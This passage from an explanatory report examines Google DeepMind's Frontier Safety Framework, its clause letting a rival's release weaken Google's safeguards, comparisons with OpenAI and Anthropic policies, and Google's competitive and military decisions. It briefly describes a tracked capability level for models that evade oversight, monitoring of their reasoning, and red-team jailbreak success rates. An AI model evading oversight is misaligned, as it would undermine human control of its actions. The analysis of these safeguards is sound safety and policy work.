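| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, critical | Help the same people cause harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| Cyber, critical | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
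| Harmful manipulation, critical (exploratory) | Substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings | 2+ |
| Stealth and situational awareness, tracked | Evade basic oversight well enough that it might undermine human control | Case by case |
| AI research acceleration, critical | Speed up AI progress well beyond historical rates | 3 |
| AI research automation, critical | Do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | 4 |

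Before the first general release of a new frontier model, Google runs early-warning tests to see how close the model is to each critical level. It sets alert thresholds slightly below these levels so that a model is less likely to reach a critical level unnoticed between assessments. It tests later versions only if it judges them meaningfully more capable.

The results leave a lot of room for judgement. Google DeepMind's August model card, *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), placed the model above the alert thresholds for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Some of the experts who tested it obtained accurate, usable information about every step of both weapons scenarios. Google still placed the model below the critical level, because the average scores were modest and the experts had to steer it towards some of the details. A more cautious evaluator might have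 concluded from the same tests that the model had reached that level.

Once a model reaches a critical level, Google secures the weights and adds deployment safeguards like those in the 2025 paper. Staff then write a safety case. Google may release the model only after "the appropriate governance function" accepts the remaining risk.

The framework does not identify that function. Its one-paragraph governance section mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews and a way to escalate disagreements. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, considered the update an improvement but called this section "thin" and found little external accountability. Darth Sahara (2026) reported in *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind*, on the Russian technology site iXBT, that 90 specialists who assess Gemini's risks would leave DeepMind in September for the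 Google unit that handles public policy and government relations. The move could make them more independent of the engineers whose models they test, but it would also put them beside colleagues whose job is to defend the company's interests.

The framework partly answers the forum reader's question of whether DeepMind would halt research without a good safety case. In that case, Google would have to hold back a general release, but it could continue training the model because the deployment safeguards are not required for further development. Only the security condition applies to training, and Google decides whether its security is adequate. A model capable of evading oversight gets regular risk assessments and, if Google thinks them necessary, extra safeguards such as monitoring of its reasoning. The framework does not require the pause that Hassabis described to Patel in 2024.

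### What the versions say about other developers

*Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) announced the first version of the framework in May 2024. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, summarizes that version in its entry *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*. The summary lists protocols for four kinds of risk and mentions no condition about other developers. Also in May 2024, Google signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a voluntary international pledge. The companies that signed promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds, and they made no exception for when a rival had gone ahead.

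The second version, in February 2025, was the most openly conditional. Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations in the field adopted similar ones. Google DeepMind (2025) was more hopeful in its announcement of that version, where it described the Seoul commitments as an important step in a collective effort and looked forward to common standards.

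Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in September 2025, no longer contains the warning about the company's own adoption. The company kept a milder statement, also in version 3.1, that the "social value" of some safeguards is "significantly reduced if not broadly applied". It does not specify which safeguards in that passage, but elsewhere it says its recommended security levels will "only be effective if the entire frontier AI field applies them". For AI that can automate AI research, it recommends security level 4 but adds that this "must be taken on by the frontier AI field as a whole".

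These sentences describe what safeguards achieve but do not commit Google to keeping or dropping them. Google DeepMind therefore no longer threatens to abandon its protocols if rivals refuse to follow, but it has not promised to keep them whatever rivals do. Version 3.1 raised the recommended security for the three misuse levels from 2 to 2+ and left the passages about rivals almost unchanged.

In both recent versions, DeepMind also assumes that other groups will not put significantly more effort into AI research than it does, so it may rely on its own progress to judge whether AI is accelerating that research. This treats DeepMind as a leader in effort, though not necessarily in results. If a rival's models are accelerating its research much more, as METR's study of Anthropic suggests may be possible, DeepMind's experience could be a poor guide to what others could do with a stolen copy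 of Gemini.

### When a rival has already released the same capability

Suppose a new Gemini model reaches the critical level for cyberattacks, and a rival has already released an equally capable model without safeguards.

Even after the rival's release, Google must still assess its model before a general release, write a safety case and get internal approval. But the rival's release can change the result. When Google decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it may consider what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them. Google DeepMind reasons that if similar models have few safeguards, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". Google could therefore approve weaker safeguards than it would have needed if it had released first.

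Google may also accept security below level 2+ if it considers that protection adequate, for example because it matches the protection of comparable models. If the rival has published its model's weights, almost any protection would match the rival's.

Google decides for itself whether the two models are equally capable, how weak the rival's safeguards are, and how much the rival's release should count. It does not have to say publicly that it relied on a rival's conduct. Google aims to inform governments when a model at a critical level poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety", but it might decide that a model that adds little to existing risk does not meet that description.

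Google may also be stricter than its rival. On 30 September it gave only restricted access to Gemini 4 Argon instead of releasing it to the public, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The framework allows small releases to trusted testers, even when a model has reached a critical level.

If the model instead reaches a critical level for AI research, Google may still compare its security with that of other companies, but the framework does not list rivals' models among the factors for judging deployment safeguards. It also requires those safeguards for risky uses inside Google, such as automating AI research. Leaving out rivals' models is sensible in this case, because their release does not make a misaligned Gemini less dangerous.

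For misuse, the marginal reasoning shows a flaw when two companies use it at once. Suppose 100 attackers each year will succeed if they find any capable model without safeguards. Suppose also that safeguards stop an attacker 99% of the time, and that each attacker tries both models.

| Rival's model | Google's model | Successful attackers |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | No safeguards | 100 |
| No safeguards | Safeguards | 100 |
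| Safeguards | No safeguards | 100 |
| Safeguards | Safeguards | About 2 |

While the rival has no safeguards, Google's safeguards prevent no attacks, so Google can correctly say that leaving them out adds no risk. The rival can correctly say the same of its own safeguards while Google has none. If both companies act on these assessments, they allow 98 attacks that they could have prevented.

### How Anthropic and OpenAI treat the same case

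OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a more demanding version of the clause. The second version of the framework, from April 2025, says OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also commits to keeping its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

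Anthropic used to have a similar exception in its Responsible Scaling Policy, with a promise to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy to separate what it would do alone from what it recommended for the industry. It said it would delay development if it had a significant lead and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant, but not necessarily if rivals were level with it. This commitment puts the mixed strategy in writing. Anthropic (2026) lists version 3.4, effective from 8 July, as the current revision.

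DeepMind's written policy commits it to less than either rival's does. DeepMind is not required to announce that it is relaxing a safeguard, does not promise to keep its safeguards stronger than a careless competitor's, and has no plan to use a lead to delay development. Google would not necessarily behave worse, since a company can do more than its policy requires, but outsiders would find it harder to show that Google had broken a promise.

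### A realistic clause or an excuse to wait

Google's defenders can argue that the clause is realistic. Safeguards annoy legitimate users, and strong security slows research. If an attacker can get the same help elsewhere, Google accepts these drawbacks for little public benefit. A company that adopted the measures anyway might also lose customers to a careless developer, which would leave more people using the less protected model. Google's open statement that its measures need wide adoption also gives governments a reason to require them of every developer.

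Critics can answer that every company could use the clause to wait for the others, for the same reasons that a conditional pause is hard to start. The clause also helps followers more than leaders, because a company that reaches a dangerous capability six months after the first can often point to a rival's release. Google seemed to be behind OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2026, so it would be in a good position to use the clause. Open-weight models make the problem worse, because a single model released without safeguards could justify weaker safeguards at other companies for years.

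At present Google's strongest competitors don't give it much of an excuse. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests from the security company Gray Swan, measures how often a single attempt to get around a model's safeguards succeeds. In November 2026, attempts to get help with chemical weapons succeeded 5.7% of the time with Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% of the time with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. On that test, OpenAI would have the better case that its rival's safeguards were weaker. Google could still point to less protected models from other developers. Only twelve companies had published frontier safety policies when METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared them in December 2025, so "the entire frontier AI field" had not yet even made similar promises.

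The realistic reading is right about misuse in the short run, as long as the rival's model stays unprotected, but it does not justify an exception without conditions. Google could keep the exception and still adopt OpenAI's requirements to announce when it is used and to remain more protective than the rival. It could also agree to restore full safeguards once the rival adds its own. Under the current framework, Google would review its safety case if new information came in, but it has no fixed duty to restore full safeguards.

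### What the law makes binding

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. If Google relies on its Frontier Safety Framework to meet this requirement, each violation of the framework could cost it up to $1 million. The law also requires a transparency report with each new frontier model. Such reports were voluntary in 2025, when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card (Fortune, 2025).

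California does not set the thresholds or specify how strong the safeguards must be. Google can change its framework if it publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days. The framework also includes the exceptions, so a company that weakens a safeguard because a rival has none may be complying fully with its own rules.

The European Union's AI Act goes further, requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, protect their models against theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. These duties apply to every such developer that sells in Europe, so Google must comply even if a rival does not. Google has also signed the EU's code of practice, a voluntary way to show compliance, which includes writing and following a safety framework. But neither the EU nor California requires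 the whole field to adopt Google's particular capability levels or RAND security levels, and Google DeepMind itself says its security recommendations must apply across the whole field to work.

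## How Google DeepMind has competed

Safety frameworks and laws still leave a company free to choose how fast it builds and whom it sells to. What Google DeepMind's leaders say about cooperation can be tested against the choices the company has made since late 2022, when it first faced strong rivals.

### After ChatGPT

Google had working chatbots in 2022 but did not release them. It feared that hallucinations (confident false statements) would damage its reputation for reliable information, according to TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on 'The Infinity Machine'* (2026), a summary of an interview with Hassabis's biographer. OpenAI released ChatGPT first, and Hassabis later admitted to Mallaby that people minded such errors far less than Google had expected.

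Google declared a "code red", an internal emergency, because it thought ChatGPT might draw users away from its search engine. Hassabis told Mallaby that he thought of it as war.

Hassabis then organised much of the response himself. DeepMind had built AlphaGo and AlphaFold with what he called strike teams, a method he knew from making video games. Managers choose when to stop open-ended research and put everyone to work on one shared codebase with a definite goal. Google Brain had nothing similar, and after the 2023 merger Hassabis applied the method to Gemini. Within two and a half years, Gemini was beating OpenAI's models on benchmarks.

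Hassabis has told Mallaby several times that Gemini no longer distracts him from AGI research, because the science now advances by improving such models. If he is right, he can't slow the commercial race without also slowing his own work towards AGI. That gives him a reason to keep competing besides Google's profits.

### "Democracies should lead"

On 4 February 2025 Google deleted its promises not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms, from the public AI Principles it had adopted in 2018. Hassabis and Manyika announced the new principles in Google's post *Responsible AI* without mentioning the deletions. Fortune (2025) reported that a spokesperson pointed to the post when the news agency AFP asked about them. Under the new principles, Google would follow widely accepted international law and human rights, and judge case by case whether a project's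 benefits substantially outweighed its risks.

Hassabis and Manyika wrote that there was "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" and that "democracies should lead in AI development". They wanted companies and governments that share democratic values to work together on AI that, among other things, "supports national security".

About a week later, at the Paris summit, Hassabis told Axios that rules for AI had to be international. Someone can want democracies to be ahead and still want every country to follow the same safety rules, and Amodei holds roughly that view. But the post invites a much smaller group to collaborate than a worldwide CERN for AGI would. China's government would also have less reason to accept common rules from a coalition that openly aimed to stay ahead of it.

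The post carried more weight than his remarks about CERN because it announced a change in company policy. Google owns the principles, and Hassabis may not have been able to prevent the change, but he put his name to the argument for it. Turner writes in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* that Hassabis later said in an interview that "nothing's changed about our principles". He may have meant the values behind them, but the two specific prohibitions were gone.

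### The late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Seven weeks after that post, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document that describes a model and its safety tests. Google had promised such reporting three times (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). In July 2023 it told the White House that it would publish a report on every major public release that surpassed existing models, and that October it accepted a similar code of conduct from the G7. In Seoul in May 2024, it agreed to explain "how, if at all" governments and other outsiders helped to assess its models (text reproduced in AGORA, 2024, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*).

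| Date in 2025 | What Google did |
|---|---|
| 25 March | Let anyone use the model, with no published safety information |
| 2 April | Told *Fortune* that a report was "forthcoming" |
| 3 April | Told TechCrunch that it had published no card because the release was "experimental" |
| 16 April | Published a six-page card that did not mention outside testing |
| 28 April | Added that outsiders had tested the model, without naming them |
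| Late June | Published a longer report |

In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter that called the delay "a troubling breach of trust", according to Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*. The campaign group PauseAI published the letter. The signatories asked Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, which would stop the company from postponing a report by calling a release experimental. They also wanted a fixed timetable for safety reports and the names of the outside testers.

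Google DeepMind replied that it was keeping its commitments and that its models went through rigorous checks, including by Britain's AI Security Institute. It also told *Time* that the institute had received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after its release.

PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* makes a stronger case on outside testing than on late publication, because reporters had asked Google directly whether governments took part in the testing and Google had not answered. The Seoul commitments set no deadline for publication, so releasing the model card three weeks late arguably violated their intent more than their wording. OpenAI also published the card for its Deep Research tool weeks late, and it released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying the model was not a frontier model.

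Google said it had tested the model before release, and the late report doesn't prove otherwise. But a conditional pause depends on companies being able to see what their rivals are doing, and Google was slow to disclose even what it had volunteered to share. It also had a lead at the time. PauseAI considers the model arguably the most capable released by then, and Google advertised that it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". In the mixed strategy, a developer uses a lead to take more care, but Google did not use its lead to finish the report before launch.

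### The Pentagon agreement

In January 2026 the Pentagon gave its AI contractors 180 days to accept contracts for "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a "supply chain risk" and ordered the military to stop using its products. OpenAI and Musk's xAI accepted the terms, though OpenAI kept some restrictions.

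On Monday 27 April, more than 580 Google employees published a letter asking Pichai to refuse classified military work. The signers included more than 20 directors and vice presidents as well as senior DeepMind researchers, according to The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*. The employees argued that Google could not monitor how the military used its AI on networks cut off from the internet. At 4 p.m. that day, Google amended an existing contract to allow its AI in classified military work, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026).

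The agreement reportedly lets the Pentagon use Gemini for "any lawful government purpose". It states that the AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But Google has no veto over lawful operations and must help adjust its safety filters when the government asks. In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), legal experts said these terms looked weaker than OpenAI's. One of them, Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, cautioned that OpenAI had published only a small part of its contract, so unpublished clauses might undo its assurances.

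In a statement quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026), Google said it was "proud to be part of a broad consortium" of companies that support national security. About a thousand people eventually signed the staff letter, but Google kept the agreement.

Alexander Turner, a co-author of the 2025 safety paper, had spent months trying to prevent it. He drafted 25 pages of alternative terms, which he describes in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026). They would have required human control over each use of force and barred the government from using the AI to turn bulk data into files on people nobody was investigating. Seven senior employees would have reviewed defence contracts. Management could have overruled them, but a yearly report to AI staff would have disclosed when it did.

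On 1 April Turner sent the plan to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. They passed him to more junior colleagues, who expected the evaluation to take months. Google signed the agreement before anyone had given him an assessment, and Turner left on 9 June. René Mayrhofer, a director of security for Google's Android system, also resigned that month, and he too cited the agreement, according to eWeek's *Google Security Leader Resigns, Says Company Has ‘Lost Its Moral Compass’*.

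Turner wants readers to think that DeepMind's leaders failed. He concedes that nobody can check his descriptions of private conversations, and he does not know what Hassabis said to Pichai. But his case has some written support, since Hassabis, Legg and DeepMind itself pledged in 2018 neither to take part in nor to support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Whether the agreement breaks that pledge is arguable. One DeepMind researcher told Nolan that models like Gemini are still too large and slow to run inside a drone, but worried that the contract would set the terms for later models that could.

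The episode was also a small test of whether rivals would show restraint together. One rival had refused the Pentagon's terms and been punished for it, and Turner hoped that a second refusal would make the position easier to hold. Google could answer that OpenAI and xAI had already signed, so the military would have powerful AI anyway and Google would only be inviting the same punishment. The reasoning is the same in the Frontier Safety Framework's clause about rivals' models, and it is close to Hassabis's claim that stopping alone is no use, although Google would have been the second company to refuse.

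### The union

DeepMind's London staff turned to a union for leverage. In a ballot of Communication Workers Union members at DeepMind, 98% supported seeking recognition, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*. If recognised, the union would represent about 1,000 people, not only the members balloted. Google DeepMind told Fortune (2026) that it valued "constructive dialogue with employees" and that the process was at an early stage.

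The staff wanted Google to restore the weapons pledge and stop the American and Israeli militaries from using its AI. They also asked for an independent ethics body and the right to refuse projects on moral grounds, as Morningstar's *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* reported in May. DeepMind's founders had sought a similar independent body from Google for years, with a say over how DeepMind's technology was used. Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily and offered talks through ACAS, Britain's workplace conciliation service. In August, Google told Nolan it would continue to negotiate in good faith.

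### Google's changing rank

Google reached the front with Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, and in late 2025 Gemini 3 outperformed every rival. This time OpenAI declared a code red. An engineer told Nolan that Google then lost ground partly because it had spent the previous summer on its chatbot and on protecting search while competitors worked on coding agents.

In May 2026 Google announced Gemini 3.5 Pro and promised to release it in June, but by August it had missed three deadlines. An engineer described working 60-hour weeks "because it is a race". Micah Hill-Smith, who runs the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, said that Google's best released model now trailed those of Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese labs, which put Google sixth or seventh.

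Google recovered quickly. On 30 September Gemini 4 Argon equalled GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's best model, on an index that combines several tests, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Four weeks later Google had the top score, as Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported. By 18 November new models from OpenAI and Anthropic had overtaken it, and Google's latest, Gemini 4 Neon, ranked third in Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). Neon roughly matched Claude Fable 5.2 on coding agents, where Google had been weak in the summer, at less than half the cost per task.

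Benchmarks can overstate how well a model works. *Google stands by Gemini 4 performance as some claim it 'struggles'* (Schoon, 2026) described complaints that Gemini 4 did worse in real use than its scores suggested, though Google defended it. Hill-Smith told Nolan that Google's main rivals, OpenAI and Anthropic, depend on having the best models, while Google could do well without them because it also owns the chips, the cloud service and the products. A slowdown would therefore threaten Google's business less than theirs.

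Google plainly did not slow down after Hassabis called Amodei's proposal for a slower pace the right direction. It then released four models in seven weeks, the fourth being Neon. Frequent releases don't by themselves prove faster research, and Neon scored only one point above Carbon.

### Did the calls follow the rank?

People often suspect that companies favour a slowdown when they are losing. If that explains Hassabis's calls for cooperation or a pause, they should cluster in the periods when Google was behind.

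| Date | What Hassabis supported | Google's position |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | A pause near AGI to study the systems | Confident, before ChatGPT |
| October 2023 | A CERN for AI safety | Behind OpenAI |
| Early 2024 | A pause if a model lies to its developers | Catching up |
| Later in 2024 | A CERN for the last years before AGI | Catching up |
| February 2025 | International rules | Catching up |
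| April 2025 | Cooperation on the final steps | At or near the front |
| June 2025 | International cooperation and adaptable rules | At or near the front |
| January 2026 | A pause if the whole world agrees | Near the front, after Gemini 3 |
| April 2026 | More coordination on safety | Losing ground |
| May 2026 | A joint facility, as a missed chance | Losing ground |
| Mid-2026 | A US-led coalition, at the G7 | Behind |
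| July 2026 | A standards body that could coordinate a slowdown | Behind |
| September 2026 | Amodei's call for a slower pace | Behind, shortly before Gemini 4 |

Nine of the 13 calls came when Google was behind, catching up or losing ground, but this does little to support the suspicion because Google spent most of those years in that position. Of the 54 months from March 2022 to September 2026, it was at or near the front for about 18 (eight before ChatGPT and ten from Gemini 2.5 Pro to early 2026). If his calls had nothing to do with rank, about a third of them, or 4.3, should fall in those 18 months, and four do. Nobody ranked chatbots in early 2022, so the eight months before ChatGPT could reasonably count as behind. Three calls would then fall in the ten remaining months at the front, compared with an expected 2.4.

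How often he calls for cooperation doesn't rise or fall with Google's rank. But with only 13 cases, the test would miss a modest effect, and many of the dates depended on when journalists asked him questions.

What he asks for may track Google's position in the race more closely. He made his most detailed proposal, the plan for the standards body, in July 2026, when Google was well behind. When it was ahead, he mostly spoke of general hopes or of conditions that nobody could meet. But the US crackdown on Anthropic's models could also explain the plan's timing, and he was most open to DeepMind itself pausing in March 2022, when he thought it was ahead.

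Trailing its rivals did not make Google itself favour a slowdown either, since Pichai responded in August 2026 by calling for acceleration. The table ends before Gemini 4, so Hassabis has had little time to show whether he will press for a slowdown now that Google is competitive again.

### Advantages that Google gave up

Google has sometimes accepted a disadvantage. Holding back its chatbots in 2022 hurt it far more than any of the later cases, because it let OpenAI become the best-known name in AI. Google did this mainly to protect its reputation, but the public still got a delay that a less cautious company would not have given it. The whole industry then learned from OpenAI's success that waiting could put a company at a large disadvantage.

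In February 2026 Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest for building voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones. It had already advanced in the contest and left after an internal ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. Two months later it signed the classified agreement. The two decisions follow a distinction Hassabis and Manyika drew in the February 2025 post, which said Google would consider whether a customer needed specially built technology or a general product. Google refused to design a weapons system but agreed to sell the military a model with many uses. The sum was small for Google, but no law required it to leave a contest it might have won.

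Google also limited the release of its strongest models. *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (Mills, 2026) reported that Google offered Gemini 4 Argon first to a small group of cybersecurity partners. Carbon also went only to selected users, even though it was then the highest-scoring model in the world and Google had just trailed its rivals for months. A company that cared only about market share would have sold Carbon to everyone. Three weeks later, however, Google released the slightly stronger Neon to the public. It had also offered Argon and Carbon at half price, so it was still trying to win business from the customers it let in.

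DeepMind and Google share a lot of safety work with competitors. By early 2025 Google's teams had published more than 300 papers on responsibility and safety, and the company said it had shared expertise and threat information with other AI developers. Competitors can use the papers and the 2025 safety plan without paying for the research. Google loses less by sharing this work than it would by publishing the methods that make Gemini more capable, but it still uses researchers' time and computing power to produce results that help its competitors.

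The delay to Gemini 3.5 Pro does not count as a sacrifice, because the engineers who spoke to Nolan blamed it on the model's poor coding ability. Google told her that it was testing the model while working on the next generation. The actual sacrifices affected who could use Google's AI and for what purposes, and none is known to have slowed the training of a Google model.

### Hassabis's part and Google's

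Hassabis organised the Gemini effort and co-signed the case for dropping the weapons pledge. He also ran the laboratory when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without its safety report, although nobody has shown that he personally chose to publish the report late. Google signed the Pentagon agreement and declined to recognise the union. Kavukcuoglu had taken over the laboratory before Google made the restricted Gemini 4 releases and the rapid series that followed, so those releases are weak evidence of what Hassabis would have done.

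Hassabis told Mallaby that he had first wanted safeguards that did not depend on trust, but later focused on "creating real trust" and taking part in safety decisions. Turner argues that the Pentagon agreement shows how little taking part achieves, since the employees who objected obtained no binding limits. Turner acknowledges that Hassabis may have prevented something worse. The withdrawal from the drone contest shows that ethical objections could still change a decision inside Google, but no published account credits Hassabis with the withdrawal.

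Hassabis told Mallaby that he was succeeding as an inventor of AI but failing as its steward, according to a summary by TBPN Digest. The summary was published four weeks before Google signed with the Pentagon.
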